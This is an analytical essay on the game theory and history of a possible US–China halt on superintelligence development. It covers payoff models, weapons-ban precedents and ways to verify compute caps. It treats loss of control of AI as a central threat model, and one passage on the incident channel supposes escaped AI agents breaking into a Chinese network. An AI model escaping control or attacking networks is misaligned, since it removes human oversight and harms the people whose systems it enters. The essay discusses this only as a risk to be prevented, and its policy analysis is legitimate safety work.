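If the United States and China both stopped developing AI and neither cheated, neither would fall behind. Sceptics expect both to cheat, because a country gains most from building when its rival has stopped. Supporters of a halt answer that a country has little reason to cheat if an AI it built in secret could destroy it too. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard game for each view.

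### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking an agreement, whatever the other side does. So both break it, and both end up worse off than if they had kept it. Most people who call a mutual halt hopeless have something like this in mind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. The institute pointed to the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

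The second game is the assurance game, also known as the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, and either can catch a hare alone. Half a stag is better than a hare, so a hunter who trusts the other goes for the stag and gains nothing by abandoning a reliable partner. But a hunter who doubts the other settles for a hare, so mistrust can still prevent them from cooperating.

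An AI race can result from either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to stop is worthless unless cheating is punished, whereas in a stag hunt, two governments that trusted each other to stop would both want to keep their word.

### A worked example

The same two countries could be in either game, depending on how dangerous they think the technology is. Suppose, for illustration, that a mutual halt is worth 0 to each state. A state that builds superintelligence alone gains 10, and its rival loses 10. If both build, the gains and losses cancel. But if either or both build, there is a chance *p* of a catastrophe, in which each state loses 100 and gets no other payoff.

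A state that cheats on a mutual halt can therefore expect 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 10 − 110*p*. That is better than 0 only if *p* is below 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

| What a state and its rival do | State's payoff if *p* = 5% | State's payoff if *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |
| The state builds, the rival stops | +4.5 | −12 |
| Both build | −5 | −20 |
| The state stops, the rival builds | −14.5 | −28 |

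At 5 per cent this is a prisoner's dilemma, because a state gains 4.5 by cheating and nothing by keeping the agreement. At 20 per cent it is an assurance game, because a state that cheated would expect to lose 12 and so would rather stop if its rival did.

But in both columns, building is still the best reply to a rival that builds. A state that stops alone faces the same chance of catastrophe and also loses the race. So a greater danger makes a halt easier to keep but doesn't bring one about. If *p* is 20 per cent, a government should stop only if it thinks its rival is more than 40 per cent likely to do the same. If *p* were 10 per cent, just above the threshold, it would have to be more than 90 per cent sure.

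If the loss from being beaten were 100 instead of 10, cheating would be no more attractive, but a government facing a 20 per cent danger would need to be about 87 per cent sure that its rival would also stop. Hendrycks and colleagues liken this view of defeat to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and they fear it could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

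The more a state would gain by building alone, the greater the danger must be before cheating stops being worthwhile. If the gain were only 5, cheating would stop being worthwhile when the danger reached just under 5 per cent. If it were 50, the danger would have to reach one in three. Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, doubts that the winner of a race would gain the power to impose its will on everyone else. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed. Someone who agrees with Mateusz should assume that the gain is fairly small, and can expect a halt to hold at a lower level of danger.

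The assumption that a second builder adds no danger gets too little scrutiny, since two laboratories could each lose control of a machine. If each had an independent 20 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe from both together would be 36 per cent. A state facing a rival that builds would then expect −36 from building and −28 from stopping, so it should stop even if the rival doesn't. With independent risks like these, that is true whenever each project's risk is above 10 per cent. The argument would be weaker if the first superintelligence ended the race, because the second project might never finish.

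### When one country is ahead

Roussel and colleagues wrote their preprint to answer the claim that a moratorium must be against a state's interest. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence. The preprint's model has two states, a leader and a follower, which each decide once whether to race or pause. If a state races and wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

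A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. At *W* = 1 the winner takes everything. A catastrophe costs both sides *C*, which can be many times the value of winning. The model also includes the size of the lead and σ, the uncertainty about who could build superintelligence or whether anyone can. If the rival pauses, a state should pause too when

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × *L* − 1,

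where *L* is its chance of losing if both make the same choice. Racing pays less when the prize is small, when a sprint makes little difference to the result, or when the state would probably win anyway.

For two evenly matched states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formula gives a threshold of about 1.6, below which both race. A similar formula for a state whose rival is racing gives a second threshold of about 8.9, above which each state pauses whatever the other does. Between the two thresholds, the states are in an assurance game, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither side can be confident that a sprint would win.

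The new result concerns unequal states. In this case the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning, and the other numbers are the same as at first. If a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, the leader has little to gain by taking risks and should pause even if its rival races. The follower should race, because it can win only by taking risks. Roussel and colleagues call this world Subversion.

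If the United States is the leader, the model suggests that China would be harder to persuade. Trump, however, cites the American lead as a reason not to make a deal. He may think the danger is small or doubt that the lead would survive a pause.

Roussel and colleagues' model also uses "pause" in an unusual sense. In the worked example nobody builds superintelligence during a mutual halt, but in the model one of the two pausing states still wins, with no risk of catastrophe. A pausing state can even beat a racing one and so prevent the danger, which is partly why pausing can be the best reply to a race. This fits a delay long enough for researchers to make the machine safe, but it fits a halt of several decades much less well. It also probably makes a pause look too attractive to the leader, who expects to win in the end.

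Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that conditions for a moratorium currently seem limited, but they think fear of losing control is growing. They cite open letters, American polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration (which 28 countries signed) and the safety institutes that governments founded afterwards. This is decent evidence of concern, but weaker evidence that the concern is large enough to change a government's choice, because governments give up far less by founding a safety institute than by leaving a race. Most of the evidence is also Western, and in their own model Beijing's fears matter a great deal.

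They list other simplifications. Real governments can change course, may not know how far ahead they are, and face elections. More than two countries might compete, which would probably make a pause harder to sustain. Assuming a one-time choice could skew the result either way, because over several years a state could resume building if it caught its rival cheating, but it could also wait for a better moment to cheat.

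### When governments disagree about the danger

Roussel and colleagues treat the cost of a catastrophe as the same for both states and leave differing beliefs for later work. Yet the two governments could easily disagree. Suppose that, in the worked example, one government puts *p* at 5 per cent and the other at 20. The first will build whatever happens. The second would keep a mutual halt, but it builds too because it expects its rival to cheat. By their own estimates, the first loses 5 and the second loses 20, although both could have had 0.

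One relaxed government is therefore enough to start the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) connects this to the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of several actors decides the outcome for all. The worried government could try to change its rival's mind with evidence, or threaten a penalty larger than the 4.5 its rival would gain by cheating. The threat would work only if the worried government could detect the cheating.

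Two governments can also fail to stop together when both are worried. If each puts the danger at 20 per cent but believes the other puts it at 5 per cent, each expects the other to build and does the same. Telling each other that they are frightened may not help much, because a country that is behind has a motive to exaggerate the danger to slow the leader down. A leader might also use safety as an excuse to keep its rival behind.

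Rendall and colleagues think something like this misunderstanding may be developing now. Their three risks are that the United States could lose a race to a rival, that the race could cause a war, and that people could lose control of the AI. In the worked example, losing the race is the loss of 10, and the other two risks both add to *p*. The risk of war adds to *p* even if people keep full control of the AI. AI is hard to count, unlike missiles, so each side might overestimate its own strength and go to war expecting to win.

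They argue that China isn't obviously racing to superintelligence, and that most of the talk about a race comes from Americans. They see American exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China as a sign that the United States hasn't consistently raced either. If they are right, an American government that puts the danger at 20 per cent is looking at the wrong row of the table. Against a rival that has stopped, it would lose 12 by building and nothing by stopping. Building anyway could also push China into the race that the American government feared.

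Whether rival states would gain by stopping together depends on how much one infers from China's restraint. Chinese companies do train frontier models, and Alibaba has talked openly about superintelligence. A country can also trail the leader by half a year without having decided to stop. Rendall and colleagues' evidence gives an American official good reason to doubt that a race is inevitable, but it doesn't establish what China would do if the United States stopped.

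They also have little confidence in a moratorium. They question whether states would accept the necessary monitoring, and expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. They would rather rivals shared safety research, which doesn't require either side to stop. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that hinder the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, because a stolen Soviet bomb would have been dangerous to Americans too. Sharing ways to control AI could help in the same way, though it would help less if the research also made the rival's AI more capable.

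### Hinton on weapons and loss of control

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, has argued that states will not cooperate on AI weapons but will cooperate against loss of control. The worked example helps explain why. If *p* is zero, as it might be for a weapon that works as intended, one state's gain is the other's loss, and a mutual halt is worth no more to them than a race. Loss of control would hurt both, so they share an interest in preventing it.

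Hinton was more pessimistic about a halt in 2023. He called a pause "utterly unrealistic" and told CNN that if the United States stopped developing AI, "China wouldn't" (Daniel, 2023, *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*). He wanted development to continue, with comparable resources devoted to making it safe. Yet in October 2025 he signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

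This is a real change in what he was prepared to support, though his views may have changed less than it suggests. The 2023 letter he declined to support called for a six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4, then a leading commercial model. The Statement concerns machines that don't yet exist, and its ban need not be permanent. He could also sign it because he thought a ban was right, even if he didn't think one was likely.

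Hinton's distinction between weapons and loss of control is hard to apply because one training run can produce both a weapon and a control problem. A model that finds flaws in a rival's networks is useful to the NSA and may also be harder to contain. Two governments that agree completely about loss of control may still refuse to stop, because they would have to give up the weapon. Hinton's argument therefore gives more reason to expect joint safety research than a halt.

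### What Beijing and Washington say

In September 2026, China's public response to the calls for a slowdown was hostile. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called for "open and inclusive development" but did not say whether China would slow down if the United States did.

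Guo was answering a question about Dario Amodei's essay, which called for a slowdown but also for continued limits on China's access to advanced chips and for preserving the American lead. *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that an editorial in the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's computing power. The question is fair, because a halt that froze an American lead would be worth less to China than to the United States. China's rejection of Amodei's package is therefore poor evidence of how it would respond to an offer on equal terms.

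Chinese leaders do talk about the danger. The head of the Ministry of State Security has called for a system to manage AI security risks. On 19 November, Xi told Trump that the two countries should make sure "AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing Xinhua. But he spoke of preventing risks, which a government can want while its companies train larger models.

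After Trump and Xi met in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese text, which has almost the same wording but calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Despite the American name, the dialogue covers AI in general, and neither text mentions a halt.

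Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". It could be useful if escaped AI agents broke into a Chinese network and Washington needed to explain quickly that it hadn't ordered an attack. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. A warning could also arrive late if a company was as slow to notice an incident as OpenAI was with Hugging Face.

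Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the planned dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. The speech contained no commitment to slow down (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The leaders met in Shenzhen nine days later and, according to the Chinese account, promised more cooperation on AI. They announced no major breakthrough, and Washington had tightened its chip controls days before the meeting (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

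Afterwards Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though he would oppose rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, also reports Bessent's argument for competing. "We must stay ahead," he said, because Chinese models were dangerous and the best defence was for American laboratories to continue at the frontier. (The two presidents had also reached an understanding about human control of military decisions, which Bessent treated as separate from the race.)

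Cooperation on testing methods and incident warnings is roughly what one would expect from Hinton's argument, since both countries can benefit from it without giving up an advantage. It could also help with the problem of differing beliefs, because if American and Chinese experts ran the same tests and saw the same failures, their governments might come to similar estimates of the danger.

Bessent's argument is weaker evidence about a mutual halt than it seems. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, building is the best reply to a rival that builds, so a government in either game could say that its laboratories must continue because China's do. A serious offer to stop if the other side stopped, on terms both could check, would be stronger evidence, but none of these statements from Washington or Beijing contains one.

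## What past weapons bans show about restraint

Neither the United States nor China has offered to stop developing AI, but states have given up weapons before. People who think a halt is impossible often reply that states only give up weapons they have little use for, which is true of most successful bans but not all.

### What makes a ban hold

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts to ban or limit weapons, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster bombs. They count an attempt as a success if it restrained what states did. They build on earlier lists by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof of factors that affect whether such attempts succeed. The paper is a longer version of the article that compares AI to electricity.

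Scharre and Lamberth don't explain how they picked the 44 attempts. The list leaves out weapons that nobody tried to ban, so it can't show how often states hold back. They call arms control the exception. They also drew their lessons from the same cases they were explaining, so the lessons may fit past cases better than future ones.

In their account, a ban needs to be desirable and feasible. States judge whether a ban is desirable by weighing a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness", which includes needless suffering, harm to civilians and the risk of upsetting the balance of power. Military value counts most. A ban is more feasible if the rule is clear, armies can follow it in practice, states can see whether others comply, and only a few states have to agree.

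Scharre and Lamberth think that fear of retaliation does more than law to sustain a ban in wartime. Hitler at first refrained from bombing British cities because he expected Britain to respond in kind. But a rule is fragile if an army can break it by accident. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin, and the London Blitz followed.

Two of the older cases show how much restraint depends on rivals. Popes banned the crossbow in 1097 and 1139, at least against Christians, but it was so effective against armoured knights that European rulers soon had crossbowmen in their armies. Japan, on the other hand, gave up guns even though they worked. Tens of thousands of its soldiers carried them when it invaded Korea in 1592. After 1603 a new government united the country, took control of gunmaking and ordered very few guns. This restraint lasted about 250 years.

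Japan could do this because it was at peace and had no dangerous rival nearby. In 1853 American warships arrived with cannons that fired 64-pound shot. Japan's coastal cannons were more than 200 years old and fired shot of six to eight pounds. The case disproves the claim that states never give up a useful weapon, but it also shows that a country that stops alone can end up with much weaker weapons than other countries.

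The claim is hard to test because people tend to judge a weapon's usefulness in hindsight. Scharre and Lamberth argue that poison gas is useful, since even the threat of it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot straight. Most states gave it up anyway, and once armies have stopped using a weapon, it is easy to say that it was never much good.

### Biological and chemical weapons

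The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of germ weapons in war, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing, producing and stockpiling them. The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The United States had already ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, the decision that Joy took as his model. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian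 president, acknowledged it in 1992.

This is probably the best historical evidence for the sceptics. A great power signed a ban, decided that the weapon was still worth having, and cheated for nearly two decades because nobody could check. The United States complied throughout and suffered no obvious harm, but it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and a country that gave up frontier AI might have no such substitute.

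The record on chemical weapons is more encouraging. In 1899 states banned gas released from projectiles, and in 1915 Germany got round the wording by releasing chlorine from canisters. The Geneva Protocol then banned all use of gas in war. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that they would stop observing it if an enemy broke it. In the Second World War, armies largely kept gas off the battlefield. Germany murdered people with gas on a vast scale, but it didn't use gas against powers that could have retaliated in kind.

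The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went further by banning possession, and it created an international body of inspectors, who watched member states destroy more than 70,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. The United States finished last, in 2023. Washington and Moscow destroyed arsenals they had spent decades building, which is evidence against the idea that states never disarm, although both kept their nuclear weapons.

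Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. Inspectors oversaw the removal and destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later found that Syrian government forces had used sarin and chlorine again. Scharre and Lamberth argue that Syria used gas because its victims couldn't retaliate. Chlorine is also an industrial chemical used to purify water, so inspectors could never have removed all of it from the country.

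### Two readings of the nuclear record

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its representative at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear work, starting with uranium mining. The authority could inspect any country, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and it objected to losing its veto. The talks stalled, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

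The Baruch Plan is the nearest precedent for a worldwide halt proposed by the country in the lead, and it failed largely because of disagreement over who should go first. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues avoids some of this problem because both powers would stop at the same time and keep a veto. However, the vetoes would make it harder to enforce than the Baruch Plan.

The United States and the Soviet Union later agreed to restrict nuclear tests. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It allowed underground tests, which both sides continued. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban every test but has never come into force, though most nuclear states had stopped testing by the end of the 1990s. So the rivals accepted limits on improving the weapon they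 valued most, without giving it up.

People disagree most about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-armed states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return they get access to civilian nuclear power, under international inspection.

Nine states have nuclear weapons today. Scharre and Lamberth consider this a tremendous success, because many people around 1970 expected 25 to 30 nuclear-armed states within a few decades. North Korea is the only state that has left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it.

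*The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion piece in the Washington Free Beacon, treats the same numbers as a failure, since four more countries have acquired the bomb. It argues that American power did far more than the treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Most allies went without them because they trusted the United States to defend them, while Israel built its arsenal when American support was uncertain. South Korea and Japan are now discussing nuclear weapons because they have similar doubts.

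The piece replied to the writer Sebastian Mallaby, who had called for an AI equivalent of the treaty. It argues that Washington can't offer a comparable guarantee for AI. Cyberattacks happen all the time, so no sensible leader would give up advanced defensive tools in the hope that someone else would punish an attacker.

American protection surely mattered a great deal, and Scharre and Lamberth's comparison may overstate the treaty's effect, because the forecast of 25 to 30 could have been too high. But Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, so they are poor evidence that it doesn't bind its members. By most accounts, Israel had a bomb before the treaty took effect in 1970. Protection also can't explain why South Africa disarmed, since it had no American guarantee. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991, as the threats around it receded and apartheid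 was ending.

American protection and the treaty probably reinforced each other. A protected ally had less need for a bomb, and inspections gave it some assurance that its neighbours weren't building one. Force played a part too. Scharre and Lamberth include Syria among the countries whose nuclear ambitions the treaty helped to contain, but Israel bombed Syria's suspected reactor in 2007.

On either reading, the treaty is a weak precedent for a halt by the leading powers. The five recognised nuclear states promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith, and all five still have their weapons. The treaty is more useful as evidence about third countries. If the United States and China had already agreed to stop training frontier models, the nuclear record suggests that a mixture of protection, inspection, trade and threats could keep most other countries from starting. It provides little evidence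 about whether the two would agree to stop.

### Blinding lasers and landmines

In 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had come to rely on them. Nobody inspects armies for compliance, and many armies could build such a laser, but Scharre and Lamberth report that none has fielded one. They think the ban has held partly because it is narrow. Armies may still use "dazzlers", lasers that blind an enemy temporarily, so they lose very little on the battlefield by complying.

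The ban on blinding lasers should encourage people who want to ban a machine before anyone builds it. But states gave up little by accepting that ban, because a dazzler, which is still permitted, does much the same job. They would give up more by banning superintelligence, since no permitted system would do what Aschenbrenner expects of it.

Anti-personnel mines were a harder case, because armies already had them in large numbers. In 1980 states agreed rules to keep mines away from civilians, for instance by marking minefields with signs or fences. Many armies ignored these rules, and by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. Campaigners then pushed for a complete ban, and in 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty, which forbids making, stockpiling, transferring and using the mines. The treaty has no formal inspections, but members must report on the destruction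 of their stocks. By 2022 states had destroyed or removed more than 53 million mines.

The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* counts 35 states outside the treaty, including India and Israel.

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. The Polish and Baltic defence ministers said that military threats had increased significantly, and the speaker of Lithuania's parliament complained that the enemy was "not bound by any conventions" (TRT World's *Poland, Baltics signal intent to withdraw from landmines treaty*).

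Of the five, Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines and Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). But when the withdrawals were first proposed, Estonia said it had no plans to use mines.

Withdrawing from the Mine Ban Treaty takes six months, and the withdrawal doesn't take effect if the state is at war when that period ends. Ukraine therefore can't leave lawfully while it is fighting Russia. It has tried to "suspend" the treaty instead, which *Landmine Monitor 2025* calls unlawful. In 2022, Human Rights Watch found no credible evidence that Ukrainian forces were using anti-personnel mines. The National reports that by 2026 Ukraine was using and producing them, including 3D-printed mines that drones can drop.

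Although the United States never joined the treaty banning antipersonnel mines, it promised in 2014 to use them only on the Korean Peninsula. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* reports that the Trump administration reversed earlier American limits in 2025. The mines had not become any less horrible. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020.

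So sceptics are right that states may take back a weapon when they feel threatened. But the state that threatened these five had never accepted the ban, so their experience resembles a unilateral halt much more than a mutual one. Most members have also stayed in the treaty. Membership has gone from 166 in December 2025 to 162 now, because the five left and Lebanon, in the middle of a conflict, joined as they were leaving.

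Finland's timetable also suggests a benefit of banning possession. It left the treaty in early 2026 but won't start making mines until 2028, so its neighbours have about two years' warning. A country that left an AI treaty might need much less time to resume development if it still had its chips.

### Research, possession and use

None of the 44 attempts banned research. The treaties of 1868 to 1936 restricted gas, bullets, aircraft and submarines, but Lamberth and Scharre note that these treaties didn't restrict the underlying science. The biological convention allows work with germs for peaceful and protective purposes, and the non-proliferation treaty promises its members nuclear technology. Joy's proposal to limit the pursuit of knowledge therefore has no real precedent among these cases. That doesn't prove it would fail, but the Soviet example suggests one difficulty, since a laboratory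 studying anthrax to make a vaccine can look much like one studying it to make a weapon.

Scharre and Lamberth's verdicts on the other kinds of limit date from 2022, before the withdrawals from the mine treaty.

| What states limited | Examples | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Use in some circumstances | Submarine attacks on merchant ships; the 1980 rules on mines | Failed |
| All use | Gas from projectiles (1899) | Failed |
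| All use | Expanding bullets in war; blinding lasers | Successful |
| Testing | Nuclear explosions | Generally successful |
| Deployment in certain places | Nuclear weapons on the seabed; any weapons in Antarctica | Successful |
| Possession | Biological and chemical weapons; anti-personnel mines | Generally successful, with exceptions |
| Possession | Intermediate-range missiles | Successful in the Cold War, then collapsed |

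Rules that allow a weapon but limit how it can be used have the worst record. Submarine crews were supposed to surface and warn a merchant ship before sinking it, which left them exposed even to lightly armed ships. Germany tried to follow this rule early in the First World War, then gave up. A complete ban is easier to understand and leaves less room for excuses. Rules that allow autonomous weapons against some targets but not others may fail in the same way as the submarine rule.

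Bans on possession have an extra advantage in wartime because an army can't quickly turn to a weapon it doesn't have. Scharre and Lamberth think restraint over gas, submarines and bombing might have been easier if armies had not already had these weapons when their wars began.

But even good agreements can stop suiting the countries that signed them. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to eliminate ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The agreement collapsed in 2019 after years of Russian violations, and both countries had worried that it didn't bind China. The United States had already left a treaty with Moscow on missile defences because of threats from North Korea and Iran. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing could also collapse if a third country caught up.

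A cap on training compute doesn't fit neatly into any row, but it most resembles a ban on nuclear tests. Both let states keep what they already have but forbid an expensive step towards something better. Engineers can make some progress without that step, by simulating explosions or by finding more efficient training methods. A training run is harder to detect than a nuclear test, however, because it doesn't produce a signal like the one that instruments in other countries can pick up from an explosion.

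### Where AI resembles the successes and the failures

Frontier AI has some of the features that helped past bans. Only two countries are near the frontier, and the Cold War treaties show that two powers can make a deal much more easily than twenty. Training also depends on chips that few companies can make, much as nuclear weapons depend on materials that are hard to produce. No army relies on superintelligence yet, and Scharre and Lamberth think a weapon is easier to ban before armies depend on it and officials are defending it.

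But frontier AI could also be extremely valuable, and high value is the most common reason that bans fail. Scharre and Lamberth warn that armed forces see AI as "game-changing", and that this belief could prevent restraint even if it is exaggerated. States may also want to keep a new technology until they know what it can do. Scharre and Lamberth note that the horror of gas and nuclear weapons became fully clear only after armies had used them.

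"No AI" is also a far vaguer rule than "no gas". Scharre and Lamberth advise states to write early bans around a weapon's purpose, as they did with blinding lasers, because nobody can predict the technical details. The 1899 rule on gas covered projectiles but not canisters, and a compute cap could similarly miss a new training method. But under a rule about purpose, a company can always say that it never meant to build superintelligence.

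The record of past weapons bans is much less encouraging for limits on small military models. Many countries can make them, armies already use them, and a drone that chooses its own targets can look just like one that doesn't. Past limits failed under roughly these conditions. A narrow ban, such as one on autonomous weapons that hunt people, might still hold if armies had other ways to do the same job.

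### Why a record of weapons may mislead

All these bans let the civilian economy keep almost everything it wanted. States could ban poison gas and keep chemistry, or limit bombers and keep passenger aircraft. A halt at the frontier would cost civilians the next general model too, so past bans may make it look easier than it would be. (A ban on one AI weapon wouldn't have this problem.)

The record of past weapons bans may also understate the chance of restraint with superintelligence. Most weapons endanger the enemy far more than their owner, so restraint in using them depends mostly on fear of retaliation. A state that thinks it could lose control of superintelligence has a reason to hold back even when no rival can punish it. The closest parallels, both partial, are germs that might infect the army releasing them and fallout from a country's own nuclear tests. But the Soviet biological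 weapons programme shows that a government may accept such a danger.

A final difference is what counts as success. Scharre and Lamberth reasonably call the chemical weapons ban generally successful despite Syria, because one violator did terrible harm without destroying everyone else's restraint. Someone who fears superintelligence can't accept exceptions so easily. If one secret project could cause a permanent loss of control, a ban could fail completely even if nearly every state obeyed it for decades. The Soviet Union's secret programme lasted nearly two decades.

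## Whether a halt could be checked

McGinnis's objection that people can do AI research in a garage still holds for small models. But training a frontier model takes so many chips and so much electricity (as much as a town uses) that inspectors have something physical to look for, at least while training needs this much of both.

### The size of a secret training run

Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an Nvidia H100. Suppose also that a training run uses 40 per cent of that speed, lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds) and needs 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. Each chip then contributes

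10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Dividing the size of a run by this figure gives the number of chips it needs.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Chips | Power | American homes using as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 MW | 37,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 MW | 3,700 |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 MW | 370 |

The last column converts power to homes using a comparison from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which equates 6 megawatts with about 5,500 homes. Using that paper's lower figure of 1.2 kilowatts per chip would reduce the power figures by about a seventh.

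Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with 10,000 chips or more. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A site big enough for a run of 10²⁶ would therefore probably attract attention, but one that could manage 10²⁴, the limit in their treaty, might not. Cheats can also use fewer chips for longer. A run of 10²⁶ spread over a full year would need only about 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts.

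Better algorithms and chips make a halt harder to check. At the threefold yearly gain in algorithms mentioned earlier, a cap would have to fall by two-thirds every year to prevent the same abilities. Chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. If both trends continued, a job that needs 40 megawatts today would need less than half a megawatt in three years. The draft treaty would therefore also restrict the design of more efficient AI chips.

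One advantage of a low cap is that a small violation would probably gain a state little with today's methods. States could keep running the models they already have, and a secret run just above 10²⁴ operations would involve less training than DeepSeek-R1 received. Overtaking existing frontier models would require a much larger run, which is easier to detect. However, small violations become dangerous once somebody discovers a far more efficient way to train models.

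### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart assume that governments badly want an agreement and that a cheating state would spend billions to evade it. They propose mainly tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, and a single company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits on them. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre, which would reveal any that went missing. Governments could set up a registry of chips in under a year.

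The weak point is the chips that already exist. Millions existed by 2024, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them. If inspectors found 99.9 per cent of a million chips, the missing 1,000 could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about a month, but would need nearly eight years for one of 10²⁶. Accounting this accurate might therefore be enough to enforce a high cap, but not a low one. A state could also try to make chips in secret. Scher and Thiergart think that monitoring key equipment could prevent this for years, though China already makes some AI chips and would have to open those factories to inspectors.

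Intelligence agencies can already use satellites to photograph a data centre under construction, along with its power lines and cooling equipment. But a photograph won't show whether the building contains AI chips, and in 2024 AI accounted for less than a fifth of the electricity used by data centres. Scher and Thiergart think a state could hide a cluster of 5,000 chips. It would need about 6 megawatts, and some 500 data centres around the world already had a capacity of more than 10 megawatts.

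Several hidden clusters could also work together. Companies usually train a model in one or a few large data centres, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but Google has already trained Gemini models across several. If splitting up a run of 10²⁶ operations made it 30 per cent less efficient, a state would need about 38,000 chips, or eight sites with up to 5,000 each. A government determined to cheat would probably accept the extra cost, even if a company might not. Satellite and power data are therefore good for confirming what a state has declared but rather weak at detecting sites it has planned to hide.

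### Finding out what the chips are doing

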